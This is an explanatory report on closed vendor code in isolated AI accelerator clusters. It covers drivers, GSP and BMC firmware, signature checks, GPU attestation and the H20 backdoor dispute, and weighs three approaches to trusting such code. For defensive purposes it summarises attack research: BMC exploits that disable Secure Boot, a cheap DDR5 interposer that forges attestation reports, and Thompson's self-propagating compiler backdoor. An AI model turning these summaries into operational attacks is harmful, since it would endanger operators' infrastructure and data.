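# Closed-source drivers, firmware and vendor binaries in isolated accelerator clusters

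## The closed code in an accelerator cluster and what isolation changes

An isolated cluster is a group of accelerator servers with no network connection to the outside. Accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run AI models. Data and software updates enter by controlled transfer, for instance on a disk that staff scan and carry in. Banks, defence agencies and other organisations isolate clusters to keep outsiders away from sensitive data or models. The servers still run their suppliers' software, and the operator receives much of it only as binaries, the form a machine executes, without the source code that programmers wrote. These binaries include ordinary libraries and drivers, as well as firmware, which is software that runs on a device's own processors, outside the server's operating system.

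Accelerator servers contain a lot of firmware. NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI accelerators, sells an eight-GPU server called the DGX B200. The *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, from July 2026, has 25 entries in its component tables, though some are alternatives, so no single server contains all 25. Eight other companies made some of the parts: the power supplies come from Delta or LiteOn, a switch chip from Broadcom, signal repeaters from Astera Labs, Ethernet adapters from Intel, and drives from Samsung, Micron or Kioxia. Updating the motherboard side of one server from the March release takes 85 minutes in sequence, or about 69 in parallel, and the GPU side takes another 11.

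### One training job

A program that trains a language model across several of these servers typically uses an open-source framework such as PyTorch. The framework calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear-algebra library, to multiply matrices, and cuDNN for many other neural-network operations. Both libraries are closed-source. They select GPU programs suited to each operation and launch them through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs.

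The user-space driver, which is also closed, sits beneath CUDA and turns CUDA calls into hardware commands. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traces how those commands reach the GPU. The driver writes them into a buffer in memory, puts the buffer's address and length in a queue, and then writes to a GPU register called the "doorbell", which prompts the GPU to fetch the new work. These steps bypass the operating system's kernel. Only operations that need kernel privileges, such as mapping memory, go through the driver's kernel modules.

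Kernel modules run in the operating system's kernel with full privileges. NVIDIA lists five of them in its 2026 Linux driver documentation and publishes their source. Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, and later generations work only with this open version. The user-space driver is the same closed code whether the kernel modules are open or closed. An operator can therefore read the most privileged part of the driver on the host and still not know what commands the GPU receives.

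The kernel modules in turn depend on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a processor on the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, it takes over initialization and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the server's CPU, and its firmware files come with the driver. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) decoded 1,588 types of command between the kernel driver and the GSP firmware on an eight-GPU H100 server, which gives some idea of how much GPU management happens in code the operator cannot read. Boot firmware on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP firmware before starting it.

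After each training step, the servers exchange results through their network interface cards (NICs). Copying everything through the host's memory would be slow, so one of the five kernel modules lets the NIC read and write GPU memory directly, as NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* explains. In the newer DGX B300, NVIDIA attaches the NICs directly to the GPUs. The NIC firmware therefore handles the model's weights or gradients without going through the host's operating system.

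Two more pieces of code had started before the job began. The baseboard management controller's firmware started first. The server's UEFI firmware, the successor to the BIOS, was then the first code to run on the host CPU. It set up memory and devices and loaded the operating system.

### The baseboard management controller

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate computer on the server board for managing the server remotely. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) describes it as an always-on server attached to the server. It has its own processor, memory, flash storage and operating system, usually Linux. It starts when the power cable goes live, before any host firmware runs, and stops only when that power is cut. It lets administrators switch the host on and off, use its screen and keyboard, choose what it boots and install firmware.

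All of that is also available to an attacker who controls the BMC. The US National Security Agency, or NSA (2023), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that such an attacker could disable the server's security features, alter data on attached storage and spread malicious code across a network. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's attack researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), without access to its source code, and built nine working exploits for them. From the BMC, the researchers gained control of the host's operating system without a user's password. They could also write to the host's flash chip and so switch off Secure Boot, the UEFI check on the signatures of start-up software. AMI then patched the flaws.

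Moore notes that some HPE and Dell controllers can also read and write the host's memory directly, without involving any software on the host. A compromised BMC is also difficult to clean. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks leaves the BMC's flash untouched, and one implant that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021 stayed in place by faking a firmware upgrade, so the version number a BMC reports is poor evidence of what it is running.

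Some BMC firmware is built on open-source code. Larabel (2024) reported in *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train* that NVIDIA uses OpenBMC, an open-source framework, on its high-end AI servers. The framework's public source code does not by itself show what a particular shipped image contains.

The components compare as follows on a typical NVIDIA-based server.

| Component | Where it runs | What it can reach | Who signs it | How updates arrive | Public source? |
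|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS, cuDNN | Host CPU and GPU, inside the training program | That program's memory on host and GPU | NVIDIA signs packages; Linux does not normally check libraries as they load | CUDA releases or container images | No |
| User-space driver | Host CPU, inside the training program | The same memory, plus GPU command queues and the doorbell | NVIDIA, at package level only | Driver release | No |
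| Kernel modules | Host operating system's kernel | All host memory and devices | Linux distributor or operator | Driver release, same version as the user-space driver | Yes |
| GSP firmware | GSP on each GPU | GPU memory and settings; host memory shared with the GPU | NVIDIA | Driver release | No |
| GPU boot firmware | Processors on the GPU, at start-up | GPU settings and the checks on later GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Firmware package, through the BMC or the host | No |
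| NIC firmware | Network card | Network traffic; host and GPU memory opened to the card | NVIDIA, or a customer who re-signs it | NVIDIA's network-card tools | No |
| BMC firmware | Separate computer on the server board | Power, console, boot settings and host flash; host memory on some models | Server maker | Through the BMC itself or the host | Partly, where it uses OpenBMC |
| UEFI firmware | Host CPU, before the operating system | All host memory and devices | Server maker | Through the BMC or the host | Rarely |

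### How a signature check works

A firmware update for a ConnectX network card, NVIDIA's main NIC line, involves nearly all the cryptography an operator meets.

The image is a file of several megabytes. A hash function reduces it to a short number of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two copies are identical, but not where they came from, since someone who replaces the file can also replace a hash published beside it.

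A code signature fills that gap by showing cryptographically that the holder of a given private key approved exactly these bytes. In the RSA scheme, ignoring padding, the signer takes the hash *h* of the bytes and computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where *d* is secret. Anyone with the public numbers *n* and *e* can check that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*, but cannot feasibly produce *s* without *d*. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*, the card verifies the signature before activating the image, and also refuses images for a different device model and versions on a forbidden list. Refusing old versions that still carry a valid signature is called rollback protection. Without it, an attacker could install an old, flawed image without having to forge a signature.

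The card must also verify that the public key is genuine. On BlueField, a related NVIDIA card with its own general-purpose processor, NVIDIA stores a hash of that key in fuses on the chip. Permanent code in the chip checks the key against the fused hash, then checks the next piece of software, which checks the one after it. The fuses and the permanent code are the root of trust, meaning that all later signature checks depend on them.

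A ConnectX image also contains a small program that runs on the server's CPU during start-up, which the UEFI firmware checks using certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder, and a certificate chain links each certificate to the authority that signed it, up to one the verifier already stores. Microsoft is the authority for these start-up programs. NVIDIA (2025) announced in its October 2025 release notes for the ConnectX-7 that this was the last firmware signed under Microsoft's 2011 authority, and that releases from February 2026 would use only the 2023 one. If a server lacks the new certificate and has Secure Boot on, the start-up program will not load, even though it is genuine. Operators of an isolated cluster therefore need to carry in the certificate as well, preferably before the firmware that needs it.

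Sometimes a certificate has to be revoked, or made invalid before it expires, perhaps because someone has stolen the private key. A file signed before the revocation cannot record it, so verifiers usually ask an online service, OCSP, for the certificate's current status. Gu and colleagues saw this in GPU attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of the firmware and settings it is running. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates and queries NVIDIA's OCSP service about their status. It then fetches reference manifests, NVIDIA's signed lists of expected measurements, and compares the report with them. The usual attestation procedure therefore contacts NVIDIA twice, whereas the card can check its own update without a connection.

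### What isolation takes away

Isolation helps most clearly against remote attackers. Moore's scan of the public internet found 83,659 BMCs that answered, and a properly isolated cluster has none that can be reached from there. Isolation also removes the network route out for code already inside, including implants and vendor software that sends usage and fault data (telemetry) to its maker.

This depends on the management network being isolated too. Moore points out that some boards let the BMC share the host's network port, which puts the BMC behind access rules written for the server. The DGX B200 has a dedicated BMC port, and NVIDIA's *Security* recommends connecting it to a separate, firewalled management network.

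Isolation also cuts off the online checks just described, along with live support. In 2026 a supplier to a financial company with an air-gapped site asked for help on NVIDIA's developer forum, in a thread titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. The bulletin concerned a memory-handling flaw in the GPU driver with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The site ran Dell servers and had no NVIDIA support licence, and Dell had sent the supplier to NVIDIA. The supplier asked whether patching was mandatory if the attack had to be local and the network was closed. A closed network does not rule out a local attack, which needs only a user or program already active on the server, such as a malicious package that came in with a training job.

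Isolation still leaves the code that arrived with the hardware and the code in each later update. NVIDIA ships its ConnectX-8 cards with firmware already installed, for example, so the cluster contains vendor code before the first controlled transfer. Scanning updates at the boundary offers limited protection because some firmware is encrypted. NVIDIA both signs and encrypts DGX B200 firmware, with a separate key for each class of firmware, and a scanner without those keys cannot examine the code inside. Harmful code can also corrupt a training run or destroy data without an outside connection.

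### Three questions about the same binary

Whether code came from the vendor, whether it is safe, and whether it can be kept working are separate questions. A valid signature shows only that the code came from the vendor. The BMC firmware that NVIDIA's researchers broke was AMI's own product, and it contained 18 flaws. A kernel module that an operator compiles from NVIDIA's published source has no NVIDIA signature but may still be safe.

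Keeping the code working is a separate problem, and probably takes up most of an operator's week. Components depend on one another's versions. Cisco's 2026 guide to an NVIDIA-based server lists the exact releases Cisco tested together, from the BMC firmware and GPU driver to the CUDA toolkit and NIC firmware. Faults also occur without an attacker. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days of error logs from a University of Illinois system with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. The GSP was the most failure-prone part of the GPU hardware. More than 99% of its errors left the GPU in an error state, and recovery required restarting the whole server, which in one case took 23 hours. The study classes these as hardware errors, but the logs record a request to the GSP that timed out, which could equally come from a firmware fault. An operator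 who cannot read the firmware has to ask NVIDIA which it was, and if the cluster is isolated, the operator must first transfer the logs off-site.

There are three views on how to run such code safely. The first is that operators should rely on the vendor's signatures and attestation, because the vendor knows its code best and the operator's job is to confirm that the approved versions are running. The second is that the code should be readable, so that people independent of the vendor can inspect the source and confirm that the shipped binary was built from it. The third is that operators should treat vendor code as if it were hostile and limit what each component can reach, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it.

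## The case for relying on the vendor's signatures and attestation

Relying on the vendor is appealing largely for practical reasons. NVIDIA wrote the firmware and holds the specifications of the hardware it controls. Gu and colleagues tried to work out what the GPU's security processors do, but NVIDIA's public diagrams showed the processors with little explanation. Without those specifications, a customer would struggle to judge the firmware even with its source code. The customer also could not fix any fault they found, because the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

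NVIDIA would also lose more than any single customer if someone found a backdoor, a hidden way to access or control a device. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company wrote: "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips. No kill switches. No spyware." Gülen (2025), in *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip "back doors" for China*, attributes the post to David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer.

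Reber spends most of the post arguing that such controls are a bad idea, whoever asks for them. The main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read the traffic. Researchers found flaws that allowed tampering, and the government's access alone put users off. Reber accepts software features that the owner controls, such as remote wiping of a lost phone, but calls a hardware kill switch a permanent flaw that hostile actors would eventually use.

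Even Chinese experts critical of NVIDIA, quoted in CTILS's *Experts: China shows zero tolerance for chip backdoor risks* (2025), said that a proven backdoor would be a huge blow to the company's global business.

The incentive mainly affects decisions that NVIDIA's management makes freely. It protects much less against an honest mistake, an employee acting alone or a government order that the company must keep secret. It also depends on the chance of being caught, which is lower for code that nobody outside the company can read.

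An operator can examine the hardware part of the case in the most detail. NVIDIA designs the chip, so it can put signature checks where software on the server cannot switch them off.

### How a Hopper GPU starts

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs include the H100, the H200 and the H20, a slower model made for China. NVIDIA has not published a full account of how these chips start. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together an account from the open kernel modules, NVIDIA's patents and talks, and messages they intercepted between the driver and an H100. They based the order of events on an NVIDIA engineer's answers in a developer forum thread about the GPU's root of trust.

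Some boards have an external root of trust, a separate Microchip CEC1736 controller that starts first. It controls the flash memory that holds the GPU's firmware, including the VBIOS, the GPU's counterpart to a server's BIOS. It checks and loads the firmware for the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which is on the GPU chip itself. The FSP then checks the same firmware again using its own permanent code, so an attacker who defeated the external chip would still have to get past the FSP.

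The FSP has finished its own start-up by the time the server's operating system loads the GPU driver. The driver brings the GSP firmware with it in two parts, a small loader and a much larger main program. Gu and colleagues describe five steps from there:

1. The driver copies both parts into ordinary, unprotected memory on the server and works out how much GPU memory they will need.
2. It sends the FSP a message with the loader's location, hash, public key and signature.
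3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies its signature and starts it.
4. The loader sets aside GPU memory, copies the main program into it and verifies that copy.
5. The loader starts the main program on the GSP.

In steps 3 and 4 the GPU copies the code before checking it, so software on the server cannot swap in a different file between the check and the start. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* lists a SHA-384 hash with a 3,072-bit RSA key and signature for step 2. The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so an attacker could supply a matching pair. To prevent this, the FSP must also compare the key with something it already holds, such as the fused hash on NVIDIA's BlueField cards. The kernel documentation does not describe this comparison.

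NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that once the firmware is running, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. An intruder with full administrator rights on the server can send the GPU an altered firmware file but cannot make the GPU run it. The CUDA libraries lack this protection.

The least certain part of the account is the last processor in the chain, SEC2. In confidential computing, an operating mode that encrypts data passing between the CPU and the GPU, SEC2 decrypts and verifies incoming data. The NVIDIA engineer wrote that the GSP comes before SEC2 in the chain, but the handover happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. NVIDIA's sources also conflict on which processor handles attestation. It is the FSP according to a 2023 company talk and SEC2 according to the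 patents, while the engineer said that signing happens in a partition of the GSP. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 irrelevant to security because both are inside the trusted boundary.

Accounts of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also differ. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell chips. The Linux kernel documentation describes a single procedure for Hopper and Blackwell, which is led by the FSP and does not involve SEC2. Both could be right if Blackwell products differ from one another. An operator who relies on this chain has to take such details on trust, including which processor holds the most sensitive key.

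### How a GPU attests to its firmware

The start-up checks run inside the GPU and give the operator no evidence of which firmware version passed. Attestation provides that evidence, and it depends on a Device Identity Key that NVIDIA burns into fuses in each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with hashes of its firmware, called measurements, to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. If the measured firmware changes, so does the attestation key.

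The verifier, a program that usually runs on the same server, first checks a chain of five certificates. Each is used to verify the next: NVIDIA's root certificate, then those for the GPU model, the "provisioner" (the authority that registers individual chips), the device's identity and the attestation key. The driver supplies the first three and the GPU supplies the last two. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the root it receives with a copy it already holds. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked, which an isolated cluster has to do another way.

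Next, the verifier sends the GPU a random number, called a nonce, and asks for a report. The nonce has to appear in the signed reply, so an attacker cannot pass off an old report as a new one. The report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The records are essentially numbered slots with a hash in each. The GPU signs the whole report with the attestation key.

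The verifier uses the two version numbers to select two reference manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks NVIDIA's signature on each, then compares the measured hashes against them. The GPU fails if the hash in any slot the manifests cover is not one of the values they allow for that slot.

After the GPU passes attestation, the user or the attestation software marks it as ready. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU has this mark. However, NVIDIA (2025) points out in its August release notes that users can also set the mark by hand, so the mark shows that a check took place only if the operator's procedures ensure it.

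### A match and a mismatch

lripoll96, a user of NVIDIA's attestation tools, rented a virtual machine with one H100 from Google's cloud and described the results in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*. The GPU passed attestation after a fresh start on 1 March 2026 and failed after an automatic reboot the next day.

| Check | After a fresh start, 1 March | After a reboot, 2 March |
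|---|---|---|
| Certificates, signatures, nonce and versions | Pass | Pass |
| Slot 9, expected hash | 4b3ed0f8… | 4b3ed0f8… |
| Slot 9, hash in the report | An allowed value | c80a9b62… |
| All other slots | Pass | Pass |
| Overall result | Pass | Fail |

A genuine H100 had signed the failing report, which contained the right nonce and the expected driver and VBIOS versions. Only one 48-byte hash was wrong. The same wrong value had appeared after an earlier reboot on 19 February, which makes random corruption unlikely, since that would have produced a different hash each time. Shutting the machine down completely and starting it again cleared the fault.

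None of this shows what changed. lripoll96 asked NVIDIA what slot 9 measures, because the GPU manifests label their entries only by number. An operator in this position knows that something differs from NVIDIA's list, but can't tell a harmless setting from altered code without asking NVIDIA. The company gives more detail about its network cards. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* includes a table for the ConnectX-8 that lists the content of individual slots, such as the firmware version in slot 1 and the hash of one processor's firmware in slot 2.

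Some mismatches arise because NVIDIA repairs certain Hopper GPUs by blowing fuses on the chip to permanently disable faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that these GPUs can fail attestation with drivers older than 550.127.05, even though they are genuine and untampered. A newer driver fixes the problem. An isolated cluster that still runs an older driver could therefore reject a good GPU, and staff who see several such failures may start to dismiss attestation failures that do indicate tampering.

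### What a pass proves

A passed attestation check shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU responded, and that the measured firmware and settings match values NVIDIA has approved. In an isolated cluster, this check would expose a counterfeit GPU, firmware that someone had altered in the warehouse without NVIDIA's key, or a single server out of hundreds that had missed an update.

Attestation does not show that the firmware is benign. If NVIDIA shipped firmware with a backdoor, whether by choice or under orders, it would sign that firmware like any other and put its hash in the manifest, and every GPU running it would pass. Firmware with a bug that nobody at NVIDIA has noticed would pass too. On the web page for its attestation tools, NVIDIA says that attestation proves the hardware is genuine and the firmware is authentic, which is a more precise claim than the "Absolute Trust" it promises customers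 on the same page.

The difficulty is that NVIDIA makes both the devices being checked and the reference values used to check them. For its network products, NVIDIA states that it acts as endorser of the devices and supplier of the reference values. The security firm Census Labs tested attestation on an H100 with an Intel server processor and found that the main procedures worked as expected. It objected that outsiders cannot independently verify the firmware at the root of the system, and that the signing arrangements concentrate trust in the vendors.

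NVIDIA's attestation also covers only part of the driver. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that a GPU still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module. The answer was that the driver manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The kernel module runs on the server's CPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check it directly. This gap is significant because the module negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic between the CPU and the GPU. An operator needs a separate check on the server's software to close it.

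Attestation gives some protection against a dishonest vendor. If NVIDIA wanted to attack one bank, it could put a backdoor in the firmware that every customer receives, where any of them might find it. It could instead make a special version for the bank and sign a matching manifest, but that manifest would be lasting evidence against NVIDIA if the bank compared files with another customer. This is a deterrent only if customers compare files. An isolated operator is well placed to do so because its staff already handle each file before carrying it into the cluster.

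### Which machines support it

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing, and the attestation that goes with it, in the Hopper generation. A 2026 NVIDIA support table lists support on the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. At the CC Summit (2026), an industry conference held in June, NVIDIA presented its approach to attesting a whole Vera Rubin rack, with dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches, as a single system.

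The server's CPU has to support the mode too. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* specifies AMD's EPYC Milan or Genoa, or Intel's Xeon Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids. These CPUs can run a virtual machine in encrypted memory that even the server's administrator cannot read, and produce an attestation report about it. AMD calls its version of this technology SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX. Such a protected area is generally called a trusted execution environment, or enclave.

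NVIDIA designed confidential mode mainly for customers who rent servers and do not trust the owner. The operator of an isolated cluster usually is the owner, and so accepts the mode's drawbacks without needing its main benefit. The drawbacks are greatest for large training runs. In the August 2025 release, confidential mode was incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between network cards and GPU memory. On eight-GPU Hopper servers, traffic between the GPUs also stays unencrypted. The drawbacks are much smaller for running a finished model on one server, where NVIDIA reported in mid-2026 that speeds reach up to 98% of normal.

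According to the NVIDIA engineer on the forum, the external root of trust can attest to itself and to the contents of the GPU's flash over a management connection, separately from the driver. NVIDIA's conference talk also covered this kind of attestation. This alternative may be a better fit for an operator who only wants to know whether anyone has altered the stored firmware, but it doesn't cover the GSP firmware that arrives with each driver.

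### Attacks on the CPU enclave

Depending on the CPU is also a weakness. A GPU's report shows that it came from a genuine GPU, but not which server that GPU is attached to. To establish that, the verifier relies on the software inside the CPU's enclave, and on the CPU's report that this is the expected software. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, a valid report from the GPU provides much less assurance.

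In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company van Schaik, showed that attestation reports can be forged cheaply. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard, and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same. The researchers used these repetitions to recover an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's service rated as trusted and fully up to date. With that key they could sign false reports for any computer. They then presented a GPU attestation from a different machine as their own, and passed NVIDIA's checks while running GPU jobs with no enclave.

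The work came weeks after two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap (The Hacker News, 2025). Those affected Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use older DDR4 memory. Intel (2025) confirmed that the new attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and to Xeon 6, and repeated that its product is not meant to defend against physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same view and said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel cannot fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

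NVIDIA had promised more than its partners were willing to defend. Two months before the attack became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks," such as interposers on memory buses, as a goal of confidential computing. The GPU can encrypt what it sends to the CPU, but it can't control how the CPU encrypts its own memory. According to NVIDIA's November 2026 documentation, the protected environment is still built on AMD's and Intel's technology.

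The danger is smaller for an isolated cluster than for a cloud customer, since the attacker has to open the server, fit the device and also control the operating system. Guards and locked racks help prevent physical access, but the attack could still come from someone with a reason to be there, such as a maintenance contractor, or from someone who handled the server before delivery. As one defence, Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from specific processors known to be in a secure place. This is awkward for a cloud customer but straightforward for an operator who can visit each machine and record its identity. Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the link between CPU and GPU that can be exploited without breaking the enclave.

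### The H20 dispute

All these checks assume that the vendor is honest, and in 2025 a government publicly challenged that assumption. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20 chip. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. The regulator alleged that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained anything that would allow remote access or control, and Reber's blog post followed within days.

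The United States had blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again only about two weeks before the summons. In May, two members of Congress, one from each party, had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling. One of them, Bill Foster, a physicist by training, said that the technical tools to keep AI out of the wrong hands already existed. Reber was therefore assuring China that there was no kill switch while also telling American lawmakers not to require one.

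Neither side published evidence that would let an outsider decide. The regulator's statement, printed in translation in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, attributes the claim to American AI experts without naming them. It gives no technical description of a backdoor and no test result from an H20. Heise online knew of no confirmation that the alleged functions existed. NVIDIA's post mentions "independent validation" as a principle of good security but does not cite an independent examination of the H20, and the company released no firmware source with it. NVIDIA's position is harder to prove, since a single working example would prove the regulator right. A blog post could not show that no backdoor exists, but NVIDIA could have let outsiders inspect the code.

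The regulator does not appear to have published a technical finding since. Chinese authorities announced a preliminary finding against NVIDIA in September 2025, but it came from an antitrust investigation into the company's $6.9 billion purchase of the network-equipment maker Mellanox (Fortune, 2025). Analysts saw it as leverage in trade talks, and it has no bearing on whether the H20 contains a backdoor.

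Chinese buyers have not acted as if the accusation against NVIDIA were proven. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement and company documents, which found projects worth $3.2 billion tied to restricted NVIDIA chips. Some were at universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments. The buyers may simply have had no good substitute. NVIDIA's market share is also a poor guide to how much business the accusation cost it. Its share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), but American export controls and Chinese competitors account for much of that drop.

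Attestation was available for the H20. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025, the month of Reber's post, list it among the GPUs that support confidential computing. A Chinese buyer with a suitable server could have requested an attestation report from an H20 and compared it with the manifest. A match would have shown that the chip was running firmware NVIDIA had approved, which the regulator had never disputed.

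## The case for requiring readable code, and what NVIDIA has opened since 2022

The buyer of an H20 could not have learned from attestation what its firmware does, and people who want readable code begin their argument with this limitation. With the source code, an operator can evaluate a program, fix its errors and rebuild it after the vendor stops supporting it, rather than depending on the vendor for all of this, as an operator with only a signed binary must.

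In a small example from late 2026, reading a driver's code revealed an overclock that no signature check would have caught. On 29 November, a group called QuixiAI released nvdriver, an unofficial replacement for NVIDIA's main kernel module, written with AI-assisted reverse engineering. In QuixiAI's benchmarks, an older data-centre GPU, the Tesla V100, reached 27% more memory bandwidth than under NVIDIA's own driver. Two days later, Mark Bartlett explained the gain in InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?*, after reading the code without installing it. A default setting runs the card's memory at 1,107 MHz instead of the standard 877.5 MHz. The driver lowers the speed only after a GPU fault, by which time the job has failed. On one version of the card, a user had already seen hangs and invalid numbers at the higher speed.

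When code is closed, operators depend on the vendor to repair it. NVIDIA's *615 release feedback & discussion* lists a fix in the September 2026 driver for a "rare correctness issue" on Blackwell GPUs. GPU threads run in groups, and when threads in a group take different branches of a program, they have to rejoin afterwards. This could fail in programs with two or more nested levels of such branching. The new driver patches or recompiles affected programs as they load, and programs built with a recent enough CUDA compiler never had the problem. Both remedies are closed NVIDIA software. Until they came through the controlled transfer, an isolated operator could at most rewrite its own programs to avoid the fault, and could not rewrite NVIDIA's libraries.

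### Matching the binary to the source

Reading source code helps only if the running binary came from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how badly this can go wrong. The attack goes through the compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
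2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it puts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result as the official compiler, and restores the original source.

The source of both programs is now clean, but every login program and compiler built on that machine is still compromised. Thompson added that such bugs are harder to find at lower levels, and that one in microcode, the code inside a processor that carries out its instructions, would be "almost impossible to detect."

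Programmers have developed two main defences. The first is the reproducible build, in which anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same binary, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often vary, for example because a tool records the time or handles files in a different order. Debian, a Linux distribution, has spent more than a decade removing such differences from its packages. Once a build is reproducible, several parties can compile the source separately and compare hashes, which reveals tampering that affects only one party's build. A related term, binary equivalence, means proof that the vendor built the shipped binary from the source that inspectors read.

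If every party uses the same corrupted compiler, however, they will all agree on the same corrupted binary. David A. Wheeler's doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), deals with this by bringing in a second compiler of different origin. Let *s* be the source of the suspect compiler and *A* its shipped binary, which its makers produced by compiling *s* with *A* itself. Let *T* be the second compiler, and write c(*s*, *X*) for the result of compiling *s* with *X*. The tester computes:

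- *B*₁ = c(*s*, *T*)
- *B*₂ = c(*s*, *B*₁)

*B*₁ will not match *A* bit for bit, because *T* generates instructions in its own way. But if *A* has no hidden addition of the kind Thompson described, *B*₁ and *A* both do what *s* prescribes, so they give the same output for the same input, and *B*₂ is identical to *A*. If *A* does contain such an addition, *B*₂ lacks it and differs from *A*, unless *T* contains a matching addition. The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler applied it to the GNU C compiler, among others, using Intel's compiler as *T*.

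Neither defence detects harmful code in the source itself. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor who had spent about two years earning the project's trust had hidden the harmful code in test files. The script that activated it was only in the release archives and not in the public repository, where people were more likely to look. A reproducible build from those archives would have reproduced the backdoor. Freund found it because logins had become about half a second slower. Open code had not prevented the attack, but it made the attack much easier to explain, because he could trace the cause through files that anyone could download.

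GPU programs have no such defence against Thompson's problem yet. NVIDIA's closed assembler, ptxas, or an equivalent inside the closed driver, produces the machine code for nearly every CUDA program, including those an operator writes in-house. Wheeler's method requires the compiler's source, so outsiders can't apply it here. The Blackwell fault was an honest mistake, but nobody outside NVIDIA could trace it from the machine code back to its cause in the compiler.

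### What NVIDIA has published since 2022

In May 2022 NVIDIA began publishing the source of its Linux kernel modules with driver release R515. Users can choose the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, or the GPL, the Linux kernel's own licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source. NVIDIA called the code production-ready on data-centre GPUs from the Turing and Ampere generations, which date from 2018 and 2020. Support for gaming and workstation cards was alpha quality. According to NVIDIA's early documentation, the open modules lacked power management and the company's technology for sharing one GPU between virtual machines.

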